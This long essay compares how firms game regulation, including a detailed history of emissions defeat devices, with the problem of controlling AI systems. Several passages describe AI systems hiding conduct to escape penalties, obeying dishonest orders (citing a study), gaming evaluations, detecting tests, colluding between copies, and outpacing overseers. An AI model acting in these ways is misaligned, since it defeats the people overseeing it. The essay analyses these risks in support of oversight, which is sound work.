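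He also cites an example that suggests how much friction people will accept to avoid a tax. In ancient Rome, small landowners facing heavy taxes sold themselves into slavery, since slaves were exempt, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368.

Frictions don't affect everyone equally. Fleischer observes that established companies with strong governance plan more aggressively than start-ups, as do companies that can afford elite law firms, while the politically connected bargain better with legislative staff and agency lawyers. Frictions may therefore stop most firms from exploiting a gap, but not the firms that account for most of the money. He concludes that arbitrage "cannot be eliminated", although lawmakers could constrain it better. He thinks appeals to conscience aren't enough, and responds "Not likely" to President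 Obama's call for bankers to pay a new tax instead of hiring lawyers to get around it.

Pollman adds that technology companies need public approval, a constraint close to reputation, which his list doesn't include as a separate item. This constraint is strongest for companies the public knows. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation* (2017) explains that reputation restrains hedge funds only weakly because their investors are sophisticated, the funds move easily between countries, many of them close, and outsiders can't see much of what they do. A fund therefore gains little reputation by accepting stricter oversight.

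The temptation to exploit a gap in the rules also lasts. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which brings the two prices together until no profit is left. Partnoy (2019) pointed out in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage doesn't close the price gap this way. If the law taxes one of two equivalent deals, the taxed deal keeps costing more however many people choose the other. Firms can therefore keep profiting from the gap, so they always have a reason to look for cheaper ways to exploit it. Kane's example of the two financial products depended partly on the gap becoming cheaper to exploit.

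Regulators can reduce the gain from regulatory arbitrage as well as raise its cost. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Pollman notes that scholars have mostly proposed harmonizing the laws that firms choose between, settling which country's law applies, or adopting general rules against avoidance. If two deals with the same substance get the same legal treatment, firms gain nothing by switching between them. Equal treatment is hard to achieve when the laws belong to different governments, some of which want to attract the business.

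### How courts and norms complete a contract

People who make private contracts gave up on complete specifications long ago. In economics, a *complete contingent contract* is an enforceable agreement that fixes what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why nobody can routinely write one. People can't imagine every situation, drafting terms for the ones they do imagine takes time and money, and some things that matter are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes people leave a gap deliberately, expecting a court to fill it later with better information, which is also the argument for a standard.

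Their main example compares a robot with a human mover. Designers reward the robot for carrying boxes across a room, and train it in a room with nothing in the way. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, and she will probably also feel guilty or incompetent.

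Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's reward would not reproduce this. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, and then nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hurt their chances of recovery. The mover works out what her community would condemn in the circumstances, and in hard cases she can ask a lawyer or go to court. Because she and her employer both know that a neutral process will fill the gaps, they can sign a contract they know is incomplete.

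Large economies run on incomplete contracts, and these work every day, which is encouraging for regulation. But the comparison makes regulation look somewhat easier than it is. The mover and her employer both agreed to the job and want it to go well, whereas a bank never agreed to the purpose of an interest ceiling. Courts also read contracts more generously than they read laws that punish. A judge can readily find an implied term about vases and award damages, but will hesitate to fine someone under a prohibition that the legislature didn't clearly write, as in the case of Montana's drivers. And a firm with good lawyers can study a community's norms to learn what the firm can get away with.

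Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI systems with human aims will need some equivalent of this outside structure. They want a system that can learn what conduct a community would judge wrongful in a given situation and count that judgment against it, even when the system's reward doesn't cover the conduct. They prefer this to building in a particular community's values, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Learning a community's norms also differs from learning what an individual prefers, because norms belong to groups and a person may follow one that he dislikes.

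They write that the external penalties people face, such as damages or others' refusal to do business with them, "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They are more hopeful about an artificial counterpart to guilt. People learn to feel bad about breaking rules even when nobody else reacts, and designers could similarly give a system a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

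The wording of that proposal matters because a system that weighs its expected *punishment* can reduce it by hiding what it does, just as a firm can lower *p* in Becker's formula. If the penalty depends instead on what people would think if they knew all the facts, hiding doesn't help. The designers would still have to train the system to predict that judgment, and the prediction would be another proxy. A system searching hard for high scores might find actions that its predictor rates too highly, much as a bank finds transactions for which its capital rule requires too little capital. A court can at least look at the actual transaction afterwards and change its mind.

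## The view that companies are controllable for reasons AI systems may lack

A common argument for expecting disaster from advanced AI is that the systems will pursue goals, their goals will differ from what people want, and they will be capable enough to get their way. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace rewrites this argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Companies pursue goals that aren't humanity's, and a large one can do far more than any individual, yet companies haven't taken control of the future from everyone else. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons for this, such as that companies consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat. But then the argument about AI has to include those reasons and apply only where they are missing.

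The third view of the regulatory record tries to meet that demand by arguing that what regulators have achieved with firms depends on features of firms. If so, we could learn little about controlling an AI system from even an excellent record of bank supervision. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that companies are the wrong comparison because the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and the largest risks should come from the most powerful organizations.

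### Employees who may refuse

The law controls companies by controlling the people who act for them, as O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI*. A bank can't misstate its capital unless somebody enters the false number, and that person may refuse, resign or call the regulator. An article in Lawfare applies the point to government with a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a military team to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the courts could punish the president.

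O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such people with "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to whoever instructs them and obey the law only when that helps. A henchman would avoid crimes that were likely to do its employer more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop the car. But it would have no reluctance to commit a crime that was likely to benefit its employer overall.

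Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how often people and language models follow instructions to be dishonest. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting a series of die rolls, and another 975 people and four language models received them. Higher reported numbers earned more money. In a second experiment, the task was to report earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, people carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions that asked for complete dishonesty, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

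The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which developers have since replaced. The human participants were also a weak stand-in for employees, because they were strangers playing for small sums, and an employee with a mortgage and a demanding boss has much more reason to go along. The models' obedience was also fairly easy to change. A sentence at the end of the instructions forbidding misreporting under any circumstances reduced it more than any other warning the researchers tried, while a general reminder about fairness left three of the four models mostly compliant in the die-roll task.

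Delegating to a machine may also make the person in charge less honest. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent of them chose full accuracy. The dial let them ask for cheating without describing it.

In some industries, employees' consciences have often failed to restrain companies. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, argues that people inside companies often fail to restrain them because stock options give executives and directors the same aim as the company. His examples include Purdue Pharma, which lobbied to limit the risk warnings for its opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. Outside researchers, not Volkswagen's own engineers, exposed the company's diesel software.

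Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* concedes that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically toward the outside world. But it points out that even their employees might object to a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips, as a hypothetical AI system does in a well-known thought experiment. Employees therefore probably do more to prevent catastrophe than to make a bank respect the purpose of its capital rule, since few people resign over a clever reading of a regulation.

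### Plans that people can think of and recognize

Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* argues that a company is superintelligent only in some respects. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any individual engineer because it can divide the work among specialists. Choosing a strategy is harder to divide. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could not play much better than its best player, so it would lose to the world champion.

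A group can still do better than its members by collecting everyone's ideas and using the best one. Miles models this by giving each person's ideas an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. The best of two independent ideas then averages about 111, the best of 100 about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165, and the best of a million about 197. The first 100 people therefore add about 50 points, while the next 900 add only about 15. The averages Miles quotes from his own simulation are lower and would fit a standard deviation of roughly 11.

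These figures may explain why a regulator with a small staff can cope with a large bank. If the bank has 1,000 people looking for loopholes and the agency has 100 trying to anticipate them, the best idea will come from the bank ten times in eleven. But the bank's best idea scores 165 on average and the agency's 150, so the agency is usually not far behind. By contrast, if an AI system's ideas averaged 200 with the same spread, a single one would beat the best of the bank's thousand about 19 times in 20.

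The model overstates how well companies do in two ways that Miles mentions. First, people with similar training have similar ideas. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the best of 1,000 people's ideas averages 146, less than the best from 100 independent people. Second, managers have to pick an idea before they know how it will turn out. If the ideas are independent but the managers' ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the idea they pick from the 1,000 averages 132, about what ten people would achieve with a perfect judge.

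Miles illustrates the problem of recognition with the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. In one game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators but more or less won the game. If someone at a company of human Go players had suggested that move, the people in charge would have rejected it. The same limit protects regulators. A tax scheme has to make sense to the client who pays for it, so an inspector with similar training can probably understand it too.

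How much this matters depends on whether finding loopholes is more like Go or like rocket design, where people can divide the work and combine the results. Arbital puts corporate strategy closer to Go, but a tax code has thousands of provisions, and a firm can assign different advisers to different parts of it and combine what they find. In the model, a company only picks the best of many separate ideas, so companies may be better at avoidance than it implies, and the step up to AI systems correspondingly smaller.

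### Slow reactions

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that no number of people working together could program an operating system in a minute. Miles explains why with two terms from computer networking: *throughput*, how much work a system gets through in a given time, and *latency*, how long one item takes. Mailing a disk full of data gives high throughput, but the first byte arrives days later. Companies similarly get a great deal done, but they can't react faster than the people in them, and usually react much more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them at all.

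Kane thought that firms already react faster than their regulators, but AI systems could widen that gap. If an agency takes three years to close each loophole and an AI system takes a day to find the next one, the rule works for about one day in 1,100. If the agency also responded within a day, the rule would work for one day in two. The agency's staff could use AI to find loopholes sooner, but much of the delay in changing a law comes from consultation, votes and appeals, which legislatures keep for other reasons.

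### People with something to lose

Becker's formula for deterrence works only if the offender wants to avoid the penalty. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that courts can rely on most people not wanting to go to jail, and that deterring robots will look very different.

The law can punish individuals in a company separately from the company itself. A chief executive may turn down a profitable crime because he or she would go to prison while the company got most of the profit. In Arbital's example, a company has a rival's chief executive killed, but the employees who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all of the benefit.

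*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists three obstacles to punishing AI agents in a similar way. The people who could design sanctions into the agents may not want to if it means losing business. Disabling an agent may become impossible in practice once it is more capable than the people trying to disable it. And the threat of punishment may not deter an agent with unfamiliar motives.

All three concern penalties on the system itself. A court can still fine a person or company that owns the system and profits from what it does, and a loyal AI henchman would take that fine into account. O'Keefe and colleagues think this kind of liability is useful but weak in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state. Owner liability also does nothing about a system working toward a goal its owner never gave it.

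### Courts, banks and customers

Companies need other people's cooperation. They borrow from banks, enforce their contracts in court, and sell to customers who can go elsewhere. Arbital adds that every company faces rivals, alliances and governments at least as strong as itself, all made up of people who think at the same speed. An AI system with a large enough lead in technology might not need to trade or bargain with anyone.

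Ordinary market pressure may restrain an AI system inside a firm. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy where each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing evaluations without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the agent's own score on the unauthorized task. When agents across the economy neglect useful work, firms need less human labor and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes each unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents an incentive to shift capacity back to it.

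A second effect works the other way. Neglect also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss, which would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. Suppose another hour of useful work is worth 10 to an agent, an hour on the unauthorized task is worth 8, and an economy-wide loss would destroy half of all profits. If the chance of a loss is 10 percent, useful work is worth 9.5 and the agent keeps doing it. If the chance is 60 percent, useful work is worth 7 and the agent neglects it. If widespread neglect raises the chance to 60 percent, the economy can settle into either useful work or widespread neglect.

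Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with little neglect. This is weak evidence about real economies. The restraint also exists only because the agents in Pinter's model care about profit, so it would not apply to a system indifferent to the firm's success.

Rivalry between AI systems might replace rivalry between companies. According to Arbital, copies of one system would cooperate perfectly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats this as less certain, using the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The copies might settle for any flight at all or compete fiercely, and neither could easily predict what the other would do.

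### Central banks as a success

Some AI safety writers are more impressed by how well institutions behave. Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, which is a very loose specification, and the Fed broadly does so by lawful means. If an AI system had the Fed's abilities and powers and behaved as well as the Fed does, most observers would say its builder had solved the alignment problem.

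Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes the good behavior of central banks to three checks. The banks publish their reasoning, they testify before legislators whose staff economists can judge the answers, and politicians can replace their leaders. Each check can make up for weakness in another. If each missed a serious abuse one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. Rost argues that against a system far more capable than its overseers the checks would fail together, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. All three would then miss the abuse one time in ten. Rost's conclusion follows partly from his definitions, since he calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge well enough for the checks to work. It leaves open whether any AI system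 will create such a gap.

The Fed's incentives probably matter as well. Its governors earn fixed salaries with no bonus for low inflation, an arrangement that Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports for jobs that are hard to measure. Developers could imitate this, for instance by not training an AI system to maximize a single number.

AI systems are also easier to control than institutions in some ways. Developers can make a thousand copies of a model, put each through a different staged crisis and see which ones cheat, which a bank examiner can't do with a bank. They can also examine the model's internal computations and retrain it, while nobody can do either to a bank's staff. Rost cautions that current inspection methods pick out individual features of a model without explaining its decisions. Copying is also useful to firms themselves. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms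 will look like* expects companies staffed by AI to pass knowledge perfectly from one worker to another, which would include knowledge of a loophole.

Retraining could teach AI agents to refuse orders that a henchman would carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders. They would have the agents work out what the law requires rather than follow a fixed list of prohibitions, and they think current models already read statutes well enough to do so. But they expect some customers to want henchmen, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people sometimes disagree about which orders a subordinate should refuse.

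Researchers could test several of the differences between firms and AI systems now. Others are forecasts about systems that may never exist.

| What restrains firms | What researchers could test now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may refuse | How often a model carries out dishonest orders | Whether it would still refuse when nobody could correct it |
| People must recognize a plan as good | Whether experts can judge a model's plans before seeing the results | Whether some plans will baffle even overseers who have AI help |
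| Firms react slowly | How long a model takes to find a way around a new rule | Whether agencies that use AI will keep pace |
| Managers fear punishment | Whether the threat of a penalty changes a model's choices | Whether anyone could enforce a penalty on a system that resisted |
| Firms need partners | Whether copies with different instructions work together against an overseer | Whether a system could do without human suppliers and customers |

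Miles leaves out companies that use AI because they would complicate his comparison. Regulators already deal with such companies. A bank that automates its reporting department loses some of the people who might have refused to file a false report, although its directors can still go to prison.

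## Can a test be hidden from the party it tests? Emissions defeat devices

In the 2000s, Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests. On every drive, the engine computers in its diesel cars checked whether a regulator could be testing the exhaust, and kept it clean only while a test seemed possible. Nobody had to falsify a measurement, because the laboratories' figures were accurate for how the cars ran during a test.

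### A test that anyone can look up

A new car model has to pass an emissions test before its manufacturer can sell it. The test usually takes place on a *chassis dynamometer*, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn against a varying resistance. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) describes the test that US regulators use for city driving. The car follows a fixed speed profile for 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes, stopping often and covering 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles an hour. The protocol also fixes the temperature of the laboratory and the condition of the car. Regulators publish all of this so that every manufacturer faces the same test and an independent laboratory can repeat it.

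Manufacturers can also use a published test procedure to design a car that recognizes when it is being tested. Testers in the early 1990s left the air conditioning off, and General Motors used this to distinguish tests from ordinary driving in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. When the air conditioning was on, the engine switched to a richer mixture of fuel and air, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. The company settled in 1995 for $45 million, over about 500,000 cars.

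Contag and colleagues divide any defeat device into two parts, one that monitors the conditions and one that modifies how the engine runs. The monitor can mistake ordinary drives for tests very often and still work, because the engine just runs clean for a while and the manufacturer loses little. But if it mistakes a test for an ordinary drive, the manufacturer gets caught. General Motors' monitor therefore treated every drive with the air conditioning off as a possible test.

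### Why manufacturers wanted a dirtier engine

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which harm health and help to form smog. Cockerill (2026) explains in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a judgment of the High Court in London, that NOx forms when nitrogen and oxygen react at high temperature and pressure. But hot combustion with plenty of oxygen also burns the fuel more completely, which reduces soot and carbon monoxide. Cooling the combustion to cut NOx therefore tends to increase soot and worsen fuel economy.

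Manufacturers had three main ways to control NOx, and each had a cost that drivers might notice.

| Control | How it reduces NOx | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Feeds exhaust back into the engine, lowering oxygen and temperature | More soot and higher fuel use |
| Storage catalyst | Traps NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then purges it with a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds | Extra fuel and more soot |
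| Selective catalytic reduction | Injects urea into the exhaust | A more complex system and a tank that the owner has to refill |

The filter that catches the soot clogs, so about every 500 kilometers the engine has to burn it clean. This takes 10 to 15 minutes at high exhaust temperatures and may never happen in a car that makes only short trips. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the law required 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road made the filter last longer and saved fuel, but it raised NOx emissions. Buyers notice a warning lamp or a high fuel bill but can't see NOx, so manufacturers had a commercial incentive to make this trade.

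### The truck-engine settlement of 1998

The first very large case involved defeat devices in truck engines. In 1997 an engine failed its emissions test, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined it more rigorously than usual. The agency then found the same practice at other companies. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), seven companies that made 95 percent of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the United States agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including an $83.4 million penalty. The government alleged that they had sold 1.3 million engines that met the limit during the 20-minute federal test but emitted up to three times as much nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the highway. It estimated the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, 6 percent of that year's NOx from all cars, trucks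 and industry.

The engine makers denied designing their software to beat the test. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, they argued that the agency had known for years how their electronic controls worked and had approved the test procedures. An official of the trucking association said the agency had known for seven to nine years. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, replied that the agency knew nothing until 1997 and that none of the companies had disclosed the devices as they should have. No court settled the question. The companies said a lawsuit would have taken at least two years, and they would have had to go to court every year during it for permission to sell engines.

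If the companies were right, they were closer to avoidance than to evasion, because the regulator had set a short test and they had openly built engines that passed it. The remedy would then be a better test. If Oge was right, they had concealed something the law already prohibited, and regulators needed better ways to detect it. The settlement included some of both remedies. It required the companies to pass additional tests meant to expose any new defeat devices. Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015) reports that a team at West Virginia University pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the settlement. *On-Road NOx Emission Rates from 1994-2003 Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks* (Darlington, Kahlbaum and Thompson, 2009) presents measurements the university made by driving trucks fitted with such equipment on roads in West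 Virginia and Pennsylvania.

These remedies applied to truck engines. Regulators continued to approve cars based on the published laboratory test, and manufacturers could still use what they knew about it.

### Three diesel cars in California

By 2012, researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University researchers, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, so it looked for examples of clean diesel cars in the United States. It awarded the university about $69,000 for the tests, roughly a third of the budget the researchers had proposed, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

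In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars fitted with portable instruments over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers.

| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
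|---|---|---|---|
| A | Storage catalyst | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 5 to 20 | Under 40 percent of the limit |
| C | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the researchers warmed the cars up before each road test, so cold starts could not explain the difference. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit on the highway, although they stayed under the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. Car C's results suggest that a manufacturer could meet the standard in most real driving if it accepted the cost.

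The report did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and it warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. Its engineers admitted to California's regulator on September 3, 2015, that the cars had a defeat device, and fifteen days later the EPA issued a notice of violation. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The company admitted that 11 million vehicles had the affected engines and has since paid more than 32 billion euros in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

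This study supports the view that well-designed regulation can withstand gaming, since the measurement was independent of Volkswagen and a $69,000 grant set off one of the most expensive corporate scandals in history. But the law already prohibited defeat devices, and official laboratories had been passing these models for years. The discovery also depended on luck, since the ICCT was looking for something else. Until then, Volkswagen had reason to think its chance of conviction was small, and in Becker's formula a small chance of conviction makes even a very large penalty a weak deterrent.

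### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Contag and colleagues worked out how the device operated from the engine computer's code and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. They couldn't be certain that the documents were authentic, but the key parts matched the code. The detection logic had the harmless name "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. It worked in four steps:

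1. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 degrees Celsius and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, about what it is 2,000 meters above sea level. Ordinary drives easily met these conditions, so they began in test mode.
2. The software then watched for signs that ruled out a test. One was too much time since the driver had first pressed the accelerator past a set point. Another was too many turns of the engine.
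3. From about May 2007, it also compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. Each stored profile was a pair of curves that gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a test.
4. Once the drive had left every stored profile at least once, the software switched the engine to road mode.

Suppose a car has two test profiles (the figures here are invented). After 10 minutes, the first allows a distance of 4 to 5 kilometers and the second 7 to 8. A driver who has gone 4.5 kilometers still fits the first profile but has permanently ruled out the second, so emissions stay low. The driver then reaches a faster road and has covered 10 kilometers after 15 minutes, when the first profile allows only 6 to 7. The drive now fits neither profile, and the engine runs with higher emissions from then on.

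Volkswagen's software had five profiles in 2007, seven by early 2009 and later as many as ten. Some followed one official test closely. Others were much looser, and one of them fitted ten different tests from around the world. A loose profile is less likely to miss a test, but it also fits more ordinary driving, during which the engine then has to stay clean. A car tested on rollers doesn't have to turn corners, so for the three loosest profiles engineers made the software also rule out a test if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from center for over a second.

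The firmware with this steering check is dated December 3, 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating why Volkswagen's cars polluted more on the road than in tests. Volkswagen was improving its test detection during the investigation, much as the banks Kane describes found new loopholes while regulators were still dealing with the last one.

The software used one group of engine settings in test mode and another in road mode. Documents from 2005 connect the acoustic condition to fuel injection and fuel pressure, and by 2008 the documents also connect it to the air supply, the soot filter and urea injection. The air-supply setting was especially useful because it determined how much exhaust the engine recirculated. In road mode the engine could recirculate less, producing more NOx and less soot.

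Bosch, the parts supplier, built the engine computer and wrote its software, while Volkswagen chose the settings. One Bosch manual for Volkswagen's engines has a diagram of the acoustic condition on page 3,102 of 8,771. Engineers at both companies could have read it, yet outsiders exposed the mechanism. This counts against the third view's reliance on employees to refuse such work or report it. Dividing the work may have weakened that restraint, since an engineer who wrote a general switching function, or filled in one setting among thousands, didn't necessarily have to think about what the whole system was for.

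### Searching the code instead of the exhaust

Regulators had measured only exhaust emissions and had not examined the software in the engine computer. Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches this software for places where it reads two curves at the same point in time and checks whether the distance driven lies between them. CurveDiff then compares the curves with the published emissions tests. A typical search takes under two minutes, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

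They ran it on 963 firmware images, which are copies of the software for particular engines, and it completed the analysis for 924. (Their introduction gives the total as 926.) It found a potential defeat device in 406 images, or 44 percent, but in 73 of these the detection was inactive because every profile had settings that made it reject any drive. The researchers could confirm for 247 images that the acoustic condition influenced the settings for exhaust recirculation.

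CurveDiff finds defeat devices built like Volkswagen's but can miss other designs. The researchers found one of these by hand in the Fiat 500X, a small diesel SUV sold in Europe. Its software had two sets of rules for purging the storage catalyst, which the documents call "homologation" (the official approval process) and "real driving". The homologation rules could trigger a purge only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, and only until the engine had burned 1.3 liters of fuel. After that, the car purged its catalyst less often, which used less fuel and produced less soot but released more NOx.

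Contag and colleagues point out that standard tests last about that long. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. This could be true in a narrow sense, because a timer doesn't detect anything about a test and works only if the test is over by the time the timer runs out.

If regulators searched for distance curves, manufacturers could switch to timers, air pressure, engine load or any other reading that differs between the laboratory and the road. Contag and colleagues mention that over-inflating the tires for the test requires no software at all. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy, and it is the best evidence from the car industry for the first view. Searching the code still has some value because it forces a manufacturer to replace a precise device with a cruder one. A 26-minute timer keeps emissions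 low on every short trip, whereas Volkswagen's curves could identify many of those trips as ordinary driving.

### Tests that are harder to recognize

Europe had begun to prepare on-road tests before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia results with data on European cars, for a total of 15 vehicles and 97 trips. Nearly all of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was adding real driving to the approval process. The new tests took effect from 2017. Cars with Volkswagen's device would have failed them badly, because the software let the engine pollute more when the car was in real traffic and the steering wheel was turning.

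A later ICCT report reviewed measurements of diesel cars built before the on-road tests began. It classed the NOx levels in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages as "suspicious", its label for levels that probably indicate a prohibited defeat device. The ICCT set the threshold for that label itself, based on expected engine behavior and data on other vehicles. High emissions on the road are good evidence that approval tests had failed in their purpose, but weaker evidence of cheating, because a manufacturer can tune an engine for test conditions without building anything that recognizes a test.

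In the United States, the EPA announced after the Volkswagen scandal that it would also test cars under other driving cycles and conditions chosen to resemble normal use, so manufacturers could no longer assume that a car in its laboratory would be driven on the published cycle. This testing exposed software in Ram pickup trucks with Cummins engines, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024). The government alleged that the software weakened the urea system in some normal driving. Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty and recall about 630,000 trucks. Another 330,000 trucks had undisclosed software that did not require a recall. Cummins denied the allegations and said it had seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith.

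Cummins was also one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, and it faced the same allegation a generation later. This supports the view that written rules fail against a determined optimizer, but it doesn't show what happens when detection is quick and penalties are high from the start. The 1998 civil penalty came to about $64 per engine, although the companies also had to pay for cleaner engines and repairs. The 2024 penalty came to about $1,700 per truck, but the EPA was slow, as the trucks had been on sale since 2013.

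These cases suggest that a regulator can reveal that it tests, and even what its tests are like, as long as the tests resemble a large share of normal driving. Suppose a published profile resembles 3 percent of normal driving. A cheating manufacturer can let the engine run dirty for the other 97 percent without risk. If inspectors can choose any trip from a range that covers 70 percent of normal driving, a manufacturer that wants no risk has to keep the engine clean for that 70 percent.

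A manufacturer might let the engine run dirty on half of the trips in the range. One random test then has an even chance of exposing it, and five tests have a 97 percent chance. The regulator can publish the range so that honest manufacturers know what they have to meet. It only has to keep secret which trip it will pick. The 30 percent outside the range is still open to abuse. Regulators could widen the range, but eventually they would be demanding clean exhaust in extreme cold or on the steepest roads, where it may be impractical.

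This reasoning depends on a car reacting only to signals an engineer chose. Some AI models appear to detect signs of a test even though no one programmed them to, so a realistic test may be harder to build for them.

### Whether a device has to recognize the test

European law defines a defeat device as any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to adjust the emission controls, and that makes them less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The definition doesn't mention tests. One exception is for protecting the engine from damage.

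Volkswagen's software easily fits this definition, and an English judge ruled that it did in an earlier case (Just Auto, *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests*). *Thermal windows* are harder to classify. These settings keep emission controls fully active within a range of temperatures and weaken them outside it. Suppose a car recirculates exhaust fully between 17 and 33 degrees Celsius and much less below 17. It will pass a laboratory test at 23 degrees, and it will also be clean on the road at 23 degrees, because the software doesn't distinguish between the two. But where two-thirds of driving takes place below 17 degrees, the car will run dirty most of the time.

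The EU's Court of Justice has treated windows of this kind as defeat devices even though the software doesn't detect tests. In July 2026 the High Court in London took a narrower view. About 1.6 million owners had sued many manufacturers, and the court tried the legal issues on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The claimants alleged about 40 devices but did not allege that any car had Volkswagen's. They said that around seven detected the test and the rest made the controls work well in the test and badly outside it.

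Cockerill, who heard the case, thought both sides had gone too far. On the claimants' reading, a setting that cut exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two at −10 degrees, would be a prohibited device, and almost every diesel car of the period would have broken the law. Some of the manufacturers' arguments would have left them free to do almost anything on the road as long as the car passed the test.

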